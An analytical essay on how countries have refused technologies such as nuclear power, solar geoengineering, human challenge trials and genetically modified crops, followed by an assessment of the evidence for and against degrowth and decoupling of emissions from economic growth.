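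Austria rejected nuclear power without an accident to prompt it. In November 1978, four months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 50.5% of voters opposed opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Some of them were probably voting against the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. He stayed in office, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so it gave up less than a country dependent on coal would have.

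Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and all three options on the ballot promised an eventual phase-out. Parliament set a deadline of 2010, which left most of the cost to a later generation. The winning option also let utilities finish the reactors they were building, so the number in operation rose from six to twelve by 1985. Sweden closed only two reactors for political reasons, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010, instead of completing the phase-out, parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones.

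French governments faced the same accidents and also met large protests. After the 1973 oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced, without public or parliamentary debate, a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. A state-owned utility built the plants, which now supply about 70% of French electricity. French opponents had no referendum in which to defeat the plan, while German opponents could use the courts and state governments.

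France also had little oil, gas or cheap coal, so it had more to lose from a refusal. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that Chernobyl slowed the growth in the number of plants worldwide, mainly because construction delays grew longer in democracies. Those democracies then kept older, less safe plants running. The slowdown was larger in democracies with big reserves of fossil fuel, and Qian concludes that energy companies had captured politicians there. That may be true, but voters in coal-rich areas also have less reason to want a reactor.

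### Why fewer plants meant higher costs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, though the country never voted to stop building reactors. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* recounts that in 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists meant the rules to stop construction or whether regulators had no reason to care about it. The American case fits the third condition of the four-part test poorly because nobody clearly decided against the technology.

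AI Impacts estimates that nuclear power under sensible rules could save the United States $16 billion a year on electricity, along with thousands or tens of thousands of lives. The estimate assumes that nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and would replace it for a fifth of American electricity. By 2022 coal supplied only about a fifth, so nuclear power would have to replace all of it. AI Impacts calculates that replacing natural gas instead would directly save almost no money but would still prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

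Building fewer plants also made each plant more expensive. Costs normally fall as engineers and suppliers gain experience, and economists call the fall with each doubling of total capacity the learning rate. In *Nuclear power learning rates* (2016), Peter Lang of the Australian National University calculated this rate for seven countries. He found that until about 1970 each doubling cut costs by 23% in the United States and by 27–35% in the other countries except India. After that, costs rose in every country except South Korea, by 94% per doubling in the United States and 82% in Germany. In *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s* (2017), Lang estimates that nuclear power might now cost a tenth as much if the early trend had continued, and that it could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015.

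That estimate is far too confident. It extrapolates a young industry's experience over almost half a century, and some American plants of the 1960s were cheap only because their makers sold them at fixed prices and lost money. Costs also rose in places where construction continued. The Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* notes that they climbed in both France and the United States from the 1970s to the 1990s, while China's fell as it built. Building more plants is therefore not enough to lower costs, and builders probably also need standard designs and stable rules.

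There is some direct evidence that opposition raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics. The evidence is only suggestive, because those states may also have had higher wages or stricter rules of other kinds.

Even France lost its ability to build reactors cheaply. It began only one between the early 1990s and the 2020s, and in 2025 its state auditors put the cost of recent construction above $10 per watt. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had used a cautious lower bound of $4. A long lull in orders can evidently do much of the same damage as a ban.

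### What Germany's phase-out cost

The cost of Germany's decision is the easiest to estimate because the country closed working plants, which cost little to run. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) modelled what would have happened if those reactors had kept running, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and limits on the grid. They then used it to predict every plant's hourly output from 2010 to 2019 with and without the closures, and attributed the difference to the phase-out.

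In the model, coal plants and net imports of electricity filled most of the gap. Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost at €3–8 billion a year. Most of this is the value of lives lost to air pollution from fossil fuels, and the rest includes the higher cost of generating power and the damage from extra carbon dioxide. They also counted the benefits of closing reactors, a lower risk of accidents and less radioactive waste. They concluded that policymakers would have had to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident considerably for the benefits to exceed the costs.

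Germany's nuclear phase-out is usually said to have caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. That estimate comes from a 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The total in the published version is much lower, so 1,100 deaths may be too many, though part of the change could come from placing a lower value on each death.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that it did not make Germany burn more coal. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call the common claim that it did misleading, since Germany cut coal, nuclear power and carbon emissions together. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, report that yearly nuclear output fell by 76 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2020, while renewable output rose by 150. These changes are real, but they do not answer Jarvis and colleagues, who compared what happened with what would have happened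 if Germany had kept its reactors. If the renewables had been built anyway, they would then have replaced coal and gas instead of nuclear power. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the working paper by Jarvis and colleagues found that Germany would have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity in that case.

The better reply is that Germany might not have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Graichen and Hein doubt that it would have, though they accept that coal would have fallen sooner if it had done both. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) dismisses the comparison as "revisionist history" for the same reason. But Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, writes that coal and imports filled most of the gap even after the study allowed for faster investment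 in renewables.

On Graichen and Hein's own figures, the phase-out would have added no fossil-fuel burning by 2020 only if it was responsible for about half of the decade's growth in renewables (76 of the 150 terawatt-hours). That share seems too high, because Germany had been subsidising wind and solar power generously since 2000, well before Fukushima. The phase-out probably caused deaths, though fewer than a calculation that holds renewables fixed would give.

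Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, made a different criticism, telling Grist that everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world needs in the long run as it gives up fossil fuels. He is right that a study of existing reactors cannot answer that question, because the main argument against new reactors is the cost of building them.

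Other estimates vary widely. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, gives 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes. WePlanet's emissions figure is about four times the preprint's, and nothing in the other research supports a number that high.

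In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident, and many Germans remembered the fear after Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Jarvis told Grist that the German debate had been about electricity prices and carbon emissions and hardly touched on air pollution. Under the four-part test, Germany made a real choice and accepted a cost, but few people had considered the largest part of it.

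### The reversals

Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. In June 2026 the Swiss parliament backed a government proposal to allow new plants (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*, 2026), nine years after Swiss voters approved a ban on building them. On 23 September 2026 Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a return to nuclear power. *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports that the government has 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites.

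Spain had planned since 2019 to close its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity, but on 29 November 2026 conservative parties that favour nuclear power won its general election. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) attributes the change partly to factory closures in Germany after the loss of Russian gas pushed energy prices up, but adds that energy was by no means the deciding issue in the election. Taiwan, by contrast, shut its last reactor in May 2025. Germany has not reversed its decision to close its reactors, and their owners are dismantling them.

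A parliament can repeal a nuclear ban quickly, but the country cannot quickly replace the engineers, suppliers and experienced regulators it lost while the ban was in force. Any new Italian reactor is years away. Countries that have kept their old reactors running, as Spain has so far, can reverse a phase-out cheaply, while Italy and Germany would have to build new reactors at something like today's French prices. Italy and Germany may therefore remain without nuclear power even after repealing their bans, which is a form of lock-in.

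### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the version most often discussed, aircraft would spread fine particles through the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts, which chose it as its second case, estimates that it would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and avoid $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage by the middle of the century. Indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and possibly smaller harvests, might reach $100 billion a year.

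Scientists long avoided studying solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, although no worldwide ban exists. One or two papers a year appeared until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article that made the subject respectable. By 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Most climate scientists still oppose the idea, and funding agencies tend to follow their advice. Environmental groups have also fought individual experiments, working with indigenous groups where they could. After 2010, two teams tried to run outdoor experiments in the stratosphere, but neither experiment took place. One of the teams, a Harvard project, had hoped to test its balloon in northern Sweden and closed permanently in 2024.

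Governments say they will not use geoengineering because nobody has shown that it is safe, but nobody can show that without research that opponents have blocked. AI Impacts regards this as the main reason large countries hold back. The lack of research also weakens AI Impacts' estimate of the benefits, which assumes that the particles would work roughly as expected, with small side effects. So far, refusing geoengineering has mostly deprived the world of knowledge. It may now gain some of that knowledge, because in 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor trials.

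### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. An ordinary trial has to wait until enough of its thousands of participants happen to catch the infection, which can take years, while a challenge trial can finish in two months with far fewer people.

Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect people, have an ugly history. German and Japanese doctors committed the worst abuses during the Second World War, and from 1954 researchers infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook school in New York. Such scandals led Congress in 1974 to require review boards, committees that judge whether medical research is ethical. This restraint has slowed the use of challenge trials but not banned them, and the boards have since approved dozens, including ones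 for malaria, cholera and typhoid. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls such trials indispensable to the development of R21, a malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization has endorsed, and Lindert, Mann and colleagues (2025) used one to test an mRNA influenza vaccine.

COVID-19 is the expensive example of delaying challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected. Some 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part, but researchers ran the first trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts assumes that a faster trial could have brought vaccines forward by two months. It spreads the pandemic's total cost evenly over 25 months and estimates that this would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives. Scaled up to the world, the estimate is trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives.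 Comparing American deaths before and after vaccination gives a much lower estimate of about 20,000 lives for the same two months.

Even the two months are doubtful. AI Impacts assumes that all the preparation could have been complete by July 2020, yet it reports that preparation takes at least eight months, since researchers must manufacture the virus to medical standards and work out a safe dose. If preparation had begun in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, it would have ended in September at the earliest. A two-month trial would then have finished in November, when Pfizer reported the results of its ordinary trial. Challenge trials could have saved much time only if somebody had prepared for them before the pandemic, or if researchers had exposed volunteers directly to sick people, an option AI Impacts calls very speculative.

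### Who would have gained, and who takes the blame

These totals are what the whole world might have gained, but a technology tempts only people who can collect some of the gain. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation, and leaves open whether the real temptation was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. A utility cannot charge people downwind for the cleaner air they get from nuclear power. A large country that paid for geoengineering might make a net gain of around $10 billion a year, a thousandth of the highest estimate for the world. AI Impacts is inconsistent about vaccines. In its study of challenge trials, it supposed that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by finishing two months sooner, but in the later summary it was unsure whether they could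 have earned more at all, because demand was not changing that quickly.

The doubt weakens the cases as proof that moral objections can stop a profitable technology, which is what AI Impacts wanted to know. It matters less for judging the harm done by refusal. Germans died of air pollution whether or not any company could have profited from saving them.

AI Impacts also explains why officials can hold out against such large sums. People blame a regulator for approving something that goes wrong but credit the inventors if it goes well, and usually nobody finds out when a regulator turns down something good. Review boards are an extreme case, because they need not justify their decisions and researchers cannot appeal. Officials therefore serve their own interests best by refusing or asking for more paperwork, even when approval would prevent more deaths than it caused.

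The argument is persuasive, but the asymmetry does not always hold. In the late 1980s American AIDS patients protested against the slow approval of new drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration created faster procedures. Those patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and had organised. People who will die of air pollution, or in a pandemic a few months from now, do not know who they are, so nobody speaks for them.

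### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have occasionally paused their own research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

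Researchers appear to have complied with the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. They proposed physical barriers for dangerous experiments and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made these principles into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

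The pause meets the four-part test, because the scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do and risked falling behind anyone who cheated. But they gave up little, since most work could restart in less than a year and few laboratories could do the experiments anyway. The people who decided were enthusiasts for the technology and had good reason to want the pause to end, so it was likely to be short. The dangers turned out to be slight, so a longer pause was not needed.

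### Europe and genetically modified crops

The same technique produced crops that resist insects or survive weedkiller, which Americans adopted and Europeans refused. The first modified soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, and many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food. Campaigners attacked trial plots, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and from 1998 the European Union approved no new modified crops for about six years. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules.

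Winning the case did not get the crops into European fields. Since 2015 the European Union has let member states ban the growing of an approved crop without showing that it is harmful, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. The only modified crop now grown commercially in the Union is an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain. Europeans still use the technology indirectly, because the Union imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly from modified plants, to feed its animals.

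Nobody has a good figure for what this costs. The modified maize is worth most in places like the Ebro valley, where the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through the stalks, does serious damage. Many northern farmers would have gained little from it. The loss of expertise is easier to see. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing modified crops for the European market. The early crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, and European shoppers saw little benefit for themselves, so politicians who refused the crops lost few votes.

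The EU has begun to relax its refusal for newer methods. Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the rules for genetically modified crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to treat many edited plants much like conventionally bred ones, but not those edited to tolerate weedkillers. The agreement keeps the existing rules for the older kind of modified crop and member states' power to ban it.

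## What does degrowth propose, and does the argument for it hold?

Countries that refused nuclear power or genetically modified crops kept pursuing growth by other means, whereas advocates of degrowth want rich countries to stop pursuing it. They have good evidence that growth makes environmental targets harder to meet, but much less that people would stay well while output fell, because no country has yet planned a reduction.

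### From a French word to a movement

In Paris in 1972, André Gorz used the word "décroissance" when he asked whether capitalism could survive if material production stopped growing or shrank. The year before, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist working in the United States, had argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* that production turns concentrated energy and materials into scattered waste, and that nobody can fully reverse this. Even an economy of constant size would therefore eventually run down its resources. Critics replied that the sun delivers far more energy than people use, and that with enough energy people can recycle most materials. The limit may be real, but it is probably too distant to determine policy for this century.

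A French collection of Georgescu-Roegen's essays appeared in 1979 with "décroissance" in its title. By the early 1990s, governments and large environmental groups had adopted the term "sustainable development". French activists who found that term too weak revived "décroissance" as a slogan in 2001 and called it a "missile word". The economist Serge Latouche, a long-standing critic of Western development policy in Africa, became its best-known writer. He objected to the belief in growth more than to any particular level of output, and compared giving up that belief to becoming an atheist. Italian and Catalan activists had adopted the slogan by 2006. The English word "degrowth" dates from the movement's first international conference, in Paris in 2008.

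Academics then took up the idea. Weiss and Cattaneo (2017), in *Degrowth*, reviewed 91 articles from 2006 to 2015 and found mostly conceptual essays until 2012 and more models and case studies afterward. In *Response by Giorgos Kallis to Brian Davey's review of Degrowth*, Kallis explains that he and his fellow editors, who trained as ecological economists in Barcelona, wanted to combine older writing on resource limits with ideas from French-speaking authors and from poor countries.

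The anthropologist Jason Hickel reached many English-speaking readers with *Less Is More* (2020), which dwells on inequality between rich and poor countries. That year the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito published a book on Marx and the climate that sold about half a million copies in Japan. Saito argues that Marx lost faith in ever-growing production late in life, and that degrowth requires common ownership of basic resources. Other advocates are less definite. In their 2025 review for *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Kallis and colleagues leave open whether a post-growth economy could still be capitalist, though they describe degrowth as the most openly anti-capitalist branch of the field.

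### What would shrink and what would expand

Degrowth's advocates would shrink some industries and expand others. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, want less air travel, fast fashion, industrial meat and weapons production, and fewer SUVs, cruises, mansions and private jets. They want more public transport, cycling, renewable energy and home insulation, and laws that make products last longer and easier to repair. Workers and factories from the shrinking industries would help build the clean ones. Degrowth's advocates would therefore refuse or limit some growth-oriented technologies, not technology in general, and would spend public money to spread others faster than the market does.

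Shorter working hours are central to the plan. Workers usually produce a little more per hour each year, so if output stays flat, employers need fewer hours of work, and some people lose their jobs unless everyone works less. If output per hour rose by 1% a year while total output fell by 1%, a 40-hour week would have to shrink to about 24 hours within 25 years to keep the same number of people employed. The cut would be smaller if many people moved into care or teaching, where productivity rises slowly.

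A second group of policies would protect people whose incomes fall. Governments would provide health care, education, housing and transport free or cheaply, so that households needed less money to live decently. They would guarantee a job to anyone who wanted one, and some advocates would add a basic income. Taxes on wealth and a maximum income would reduce inequality and the spending of the rich. To limit environmental damage directly, governments would cap the use of fossil fuels or other resources and lower the cap every year. Many advocates would also restrict advertising, because they think it creates wants people would not otherwise have.

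Kallis and colleagues list objections to most of these proposals. Rich people might move their money abroad. A basic income funded from income tax would depend on growth. If one country capped its fossil fuels, others might not follow. Paying for the services is probably the hardest problem, because a shrinking economy yields less tax at any given rate. Some advocates reply that a state with its own currency can create the money and use taxes to control inflation. But the new money would not increase the number of nurses, so the government would still need to move people out of other jobs, and it would have to raise taxes just when prices were rising.

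The plan also needs someone to decide which goods are less necessary. Limits on luxury have often been poorly enforced, as Europe's sumptuary laws suggest. Those laws mostly restrained people of lower rank than the lawmakers, while a ban on private jets would restrain richer people, who could hire better lawyers to fight it.

### Does growth cause the damage?

The argument for degrowth is roughly that growth increases environmental damage and technology will not break the link fast enough. Advocates add that people in rich countries can live well with less. They conclude that rich countries should plan a reduction, and that they can do it democratically.

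The first claim is strongest for materials. Kallis and colleagues use the material footprint, which counts all the biomass, metals, minerals and fossil fuels used to produce what a country consumes, including its imports. Many countries have achieved relative decoupling, with output growing faster than the footprint. But reviews of the research have found no sustained absolute decoupling, in which the footprint falls while output grows.

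Kallis and colleagues give several reasons. When a factory becomes more energy-efficient, its product becomes cheaper and people buy more of it, or spend the savings on something else. Economists call this the rebound effect, and estimates for the United States, Britain and some other European countries put it at 78–101% of the energy saved. Moving from industry to services helps less than one might expect, because service workers spend part of their pay on goods. Rich countries have also moved much of their farming and manufacturing abroad.

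The best objection to degrowth is that environmental damage depends on what people produce and how they produce it. Sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen in rich countries while their economies grew, mainly because governments regulated them. Measuring footprints in tonnes also equates a tonne of gravel with a tonne of coal, though coal does much more harm. A rebound of nearly 100% means that efficiency alone saves almost no energy. That is a reason to cap or tax pollution, but not necessarily to shrink the economy.

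Kallis and colleagues claim that growth makes it harder to cut emissions to zero, not that it makes it impossible. In that form, the first claim is hard to deny. An economy that produces more uses more energy than it otherwise would, and someone has to supply the extra energy cleanly. Whether shrinking the economy is worthwhile depends on how much harder growth makes the task.

### The arithmetic of decoupling

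A country's emissions equal its output multiplied by its emissions per unit of output. Suppose emissions must fall by 7% a year, which would halve them in about ten years. If output grows by 2% a year, emissions per unit have to fall by 8.8% a year, since 1.02 × 0.912 is about 0.93. The table gives the required yearly fall in emissions per unit for other growth rates, and for an emissions cut of 30% a year.

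| Yearly change in output | To cut emissions 7% a year | To cut emissions 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2% | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| No change | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Shrinks 1% | 6.1% | 29.3% |

Growth matters a good deal for the 7% target but hardly at all for the 30% target, so much of the dispute over decoupling comes from disagreement about how fast rich countries ought to cut.

Vogel and Hickel looked at 36 high-income countries and identified those whose output rose every year from 2013 to 2019 while their carbon dioxide emissions showed a sustained fall. They counted emissions from making imports, so a country could not qualify merely by moving its factories abroad. Eleven qualified: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

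They then took the amount of carbon dioxide that the world could still emit while keeping an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and divided it among countries in proportion to population. The 11 countries had cut emissions by an average of 1.6% a year. To stay within their shares, they needed cuts averaging 30% a year by 2025. At their actual pace, they would take more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%.

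The calculation is sound, but its result depends heavily on the benchmark. Dividing the carbon budget by population leaves very little room for a country with high emissions per person. That is a defensible view of fairness, and Vogel and Hickel regard it as a minimum because it ignores past emissions. Results also vary with the method. Kallis and colleagues cite an estimate that a fair division would require Britain to cut emissions by 10% a year, while Vogel and Hickel put the annual rate at 16% by 2025 and 22% by 2030. The 220-year figure holds only if countries never speed up their cuts.

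Degrowth would also miss the 30% target, as the table's last column shows. Vogel and Hickel come close to conceding this when they say that even scenarios in which Britain, France or Germany sharply reduces energy demand fall short of the 1.5°C shares. The remaining carbon budget has since shrunk. According to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the world can emit only another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, less than four years' emissions at the current rate. No plan to shrink output gradually could keep emissions within that budget.

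Degrowth looks more useful for a target of 1.7°C. To meet it, Britain would have had to double its rate of emissions cuts by 2025 and triple it by 2030, from about 3% a year to 6% and then 9%, so the table's 7% column is a fair guide. Britain's emissions per unit of output were falling by 5.3% a year. At that rate, its emissions fall by about 3.4% a year if the economy grows by 2%, by 5.3% if it does not grow, and by 6.2% if it shrinks by 1%. Shrinking would close most of the gap to 7%. Britain could also close it by lowering emissions per unit about two-thirds faster than it did, but that would be difficult because much of its progress came from closing coal plants, and it has none left.

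But the cost is large. An economy that shrank by 1% a year for 25 years would end up 22% smaller, and less than half the size of one that had grown by 2% a year. Kallis and colleagues cite an estimate, higher than most, that each extra degree of warming costs the world 12% of its output. So, judged by output alone, shrinking would cost a rich country far more than the fraction of a degree of warming it might prevent. Advocates reply that output is the wrong measure, and that the worst losses from warming fall on people in poorer countries.

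### GDP as a result, not a lever

Advocates also object to calculations that treat cutting GDP as the way to reduce emissions. Rikard Warlenius, a Swedish researcher, assumed that emissions per unit of output could fall by at most 4% a year. He calculated that meeting the 1.5°C target would then require world GDP to fall by 86%, and Britain's GDP per person by 97%. Hickel, in *The fallacies of GDP reductionism*, calls the figures bizarre, because degrowth would cut particular industries and any change in GDP would be a result of those cuts. He adds that the 4% came from optimistic scenarios in which the economy keeps growing, and was never a maximum.

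Hickel is right that selective cuts can reduce emissions by more than output. Suppose an industry produces 2% of a country's output and 10% of its emissions. Closing it lowers output by 2%, emissions by 10% and emissions per unit of output by about 8%. But a country can close such an industry only once. It could also do this through a carbon price or a ban, without committing to a smaller economy, and let other industries grow in its place.

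The economist Jeroen van den Bergh, one of degrowth's main critics, prefers "agrowth", which means setting strict environmental policy without regard to GDP. If neither he nor degrowth's advocates would target GDP, they differ mainly over how far it would fall and how many social reforms must come with the climate policy. Van den Bergh would say that combining the two makes the climate policy harder to pass. Advocates of degrowth answer that without protection for jobs and incomes, voters will reject strict climate policy as soon as the economy slows.

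### What newer data show

More countries are now cutting emissions while their economies grow. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by ECIU, a British group that analyses energy and climate policy, covers 113 countries. Between 2015 and 2023, 43 of them cut emissions while growing, up from 32 in the decade before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Those 43 countries produce about 46% of world output. Green reports the same results in *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, but the 92% also includes countries where emissions rose more slowly than output.

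The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, counts 40 economies that significantly reduced fossil emissions while growing in 2016–2025, up from 22 in the decade before. For 2019–2025 it counts 59, though not all of those falls are statistically significant. In *A response to Corinne Le Quéré* (November 2026), the economist Timothée Parrique objects that these figures, which Le Quéré helped produce, ignore imports. He had separate consumption data for 35 of the 59 economies. In nine of those, the greenhouse gases from everything the country consumed rose between 2019 and 2024 while emissions within its borders fell.

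Four of the nine (Luxembourg, Belgium, Austria and Australia) were also among Vogel and Hickel's eleven successes. The two studies measure somewhat different gases, and Parrique's 2024 figures are provisional, but the overlap suggests that a country can decouple for several years and then stop. Parrique's correction weakens the claim about 59 countries, but nine out of 35 is a minority, so it does not show that decoupling is an illusion.

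Global fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because war involving Iran has made oil scarcer, while total emissions, including those from deforestation, will rise slightly. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. This slowdown happened without any rich country giving up economic growth, but it is still far from a fall of 7% a year.

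### Can rich countries live well on less?

Kallis and colleagues argue that extra income improves wellbeing less and less as countries get richer. Countries typically reach the first seven of the United Nations' development goals, including ending hunger and providing schooling and clean water, at about $15,000 of output per person in 2011 prices, far below the level of any country in Western Europe. The Genuine Progress Indicator, an index that subtracts costs such as pollution from output, peaked worldwide in 1978. Public services explain more of the improvement in health than income does.

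Happiness data are harder to interpret. In the 1970s the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, and richer countries happier than poorer ones, but that a country does not get happier over time as it grows. Other economists dispute this, and the result depends on the countries, the period and the survey question. The progress index has a similar weakness, because its results depend on what its designers chose to subtract and how much weight they gave each item.

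But even if growth adds little to wellbeing, shrinking may still do harm. Kallis and colleagues report that happiness tends to fall when GDP falls, though it does not rise when GDP rises. People seem to mind losing income more than they enjoy gaining it. Kallis and colleagues think that good public services and secure jobs would reduce the harm, and they note that some measures of health have improved during recessions. That is possible, but a recession lasts a year or two, and degrowth would last for decades.

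Countries that do well on modest incomes are also an imperfect guide to degrowth. Costa Rica comes close to meeting basic needs without exceeding its share of environmental limits, though no country fully manages it. But Costa Ricans use medicines and machines developed by companies in richer countries. If income per person depends on the world's total stock of ideas, as Jones argues, then smaller research budgets in rich countries would eventually leave incomes everywhere lower than they would otherwise be. Degrowth advocates could protect those budgets, but research would then take up a growing share of a shrinking economy.

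The most direct evidence comes from computer models. A model of Canada covers 2015 to 2065 and adds a carbon price, shorter hours, green investment and larger payments to poor households. A model of France runs to 2050, and its degrowth scenario includes a job guarantee, a wealth tax and cuts in consumption and exports. In both models, low growth produced much lower emissions, and employment held up because people worked shorter hours and moved into labour-intensive jobs. Inequality fell. Public debt rose, but not to levels that Kallis and colleagues consider unsustainable.

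These results show that the plan is not contradictory, but they cannot show how people would behave. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calibrate such changes against past experience, and that national models need a better account of trade, capital and currencies. These gaps are serious because investors and skilled workers could leave a country that tried this alone.

### How good is the research?

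In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in their titles. Only 17 used a formal model, 31 analysed quantitative data and 23 analysed qualitative data such as interviews. They classed almost 90% of the studies as opinion.

Savin and van den Bergh also criticised many of the studies that did have data. Researchers had interviewed 11 people in the small Swedish town of Alingsås, described an American ecovillage of around 30 residents, and measured how squatters in the hills above Barcelona used energy. The reviewers note that squatters depend on other people having built the houses. Some of the better models gave discouraging results. In one, cutting Canada's emissions substantially meant reducing its GDP by about half. In another, shorter working hours threatened economic stability.

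The review provoked anger, and Kallis called it "a bad-faith hit piece". Parrique's *A response to Savin and van den Bergh* (2024) makes two good points. The first is that searching titles misses much of the field. The stated purpose of the model of France is to simulate degrowth, but Savin and van den Bergh left it out because the word is not in its title. A degrowth project led by the ecological economist Julia Steinberger published 33 papers, about half of them with data or models, and only two would have qualified for the review. The second point is that theory is not opinion, since by the same standard Keynes's *General Theory* would be opinion too. In the body of their article, Savin and van den Bergh describe the remaining studies as "conceptual discussion and subjective opinions", but only the shorter label became famous.

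Parrique's other complaints matter less. He says the review dismissed 507 texts as opinion, but his count includes 17 modelling studies, so the number is 490. He also objects that the review included editorials and other non-research pieces, but removing all 84 letters, notes, editorials and similar items would lower the share of texts without data or models only from 87% to about 85%.

The 90% figure therefore describes papers with "degrowth" in the title and is not grounds for dismissing the whole field. But the studies that Parrique accuses the review of missing mostly measure how much energy a decent life requires, or how far countries exceed environmental limits. They help show that a problem exists. Very few test what happens when a rich country deliberately shrinks its economy because, as Parrique himself says, nobody has tried it. The *Lancet Planetary Health* review has the opposite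 bias. Nine leading post-growth researchers wrote it and chose the work they thought most important, so it shows the field at its best.

Savin and van den Bergh have their own preferred position, as van den Bergh has argued for agrowth since 2011. In *Assessing degrowth*, they suggest that journals chose sympathetic reviewers, which would explain why so many weak papers were published. They offer no direct evidence for this, though about 100 of the articles did appear in special issues, whose editors often already favour the subject.

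### Could a democracy manage it?

The American economist Benjamin Friedman gives the strongest reason to doubt the argument for degrowth. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) he argues that people judge their standard of living by comparing it with what they had before and with what others have. When most people are getting better off, the comparison with their own past satisfies them, and they worry less about whether others are catching up. They become more willing to accept immigrants, extend rights to minorities and pay for the poor. When living standards stagnate, people can feel better off only by comparison with others, so they guard their position.

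Friedman supports this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Many American farmers did badly in the 1880s and early 1890s, and Southern states passed harsh segregation laws in the 1890s. Civil rights laws came during the long boom after 1945. In Germany, the depression helped Hitler gain power. In Friedman's account, what matters is whether living standards are still rising, so a high income does not protect a country.

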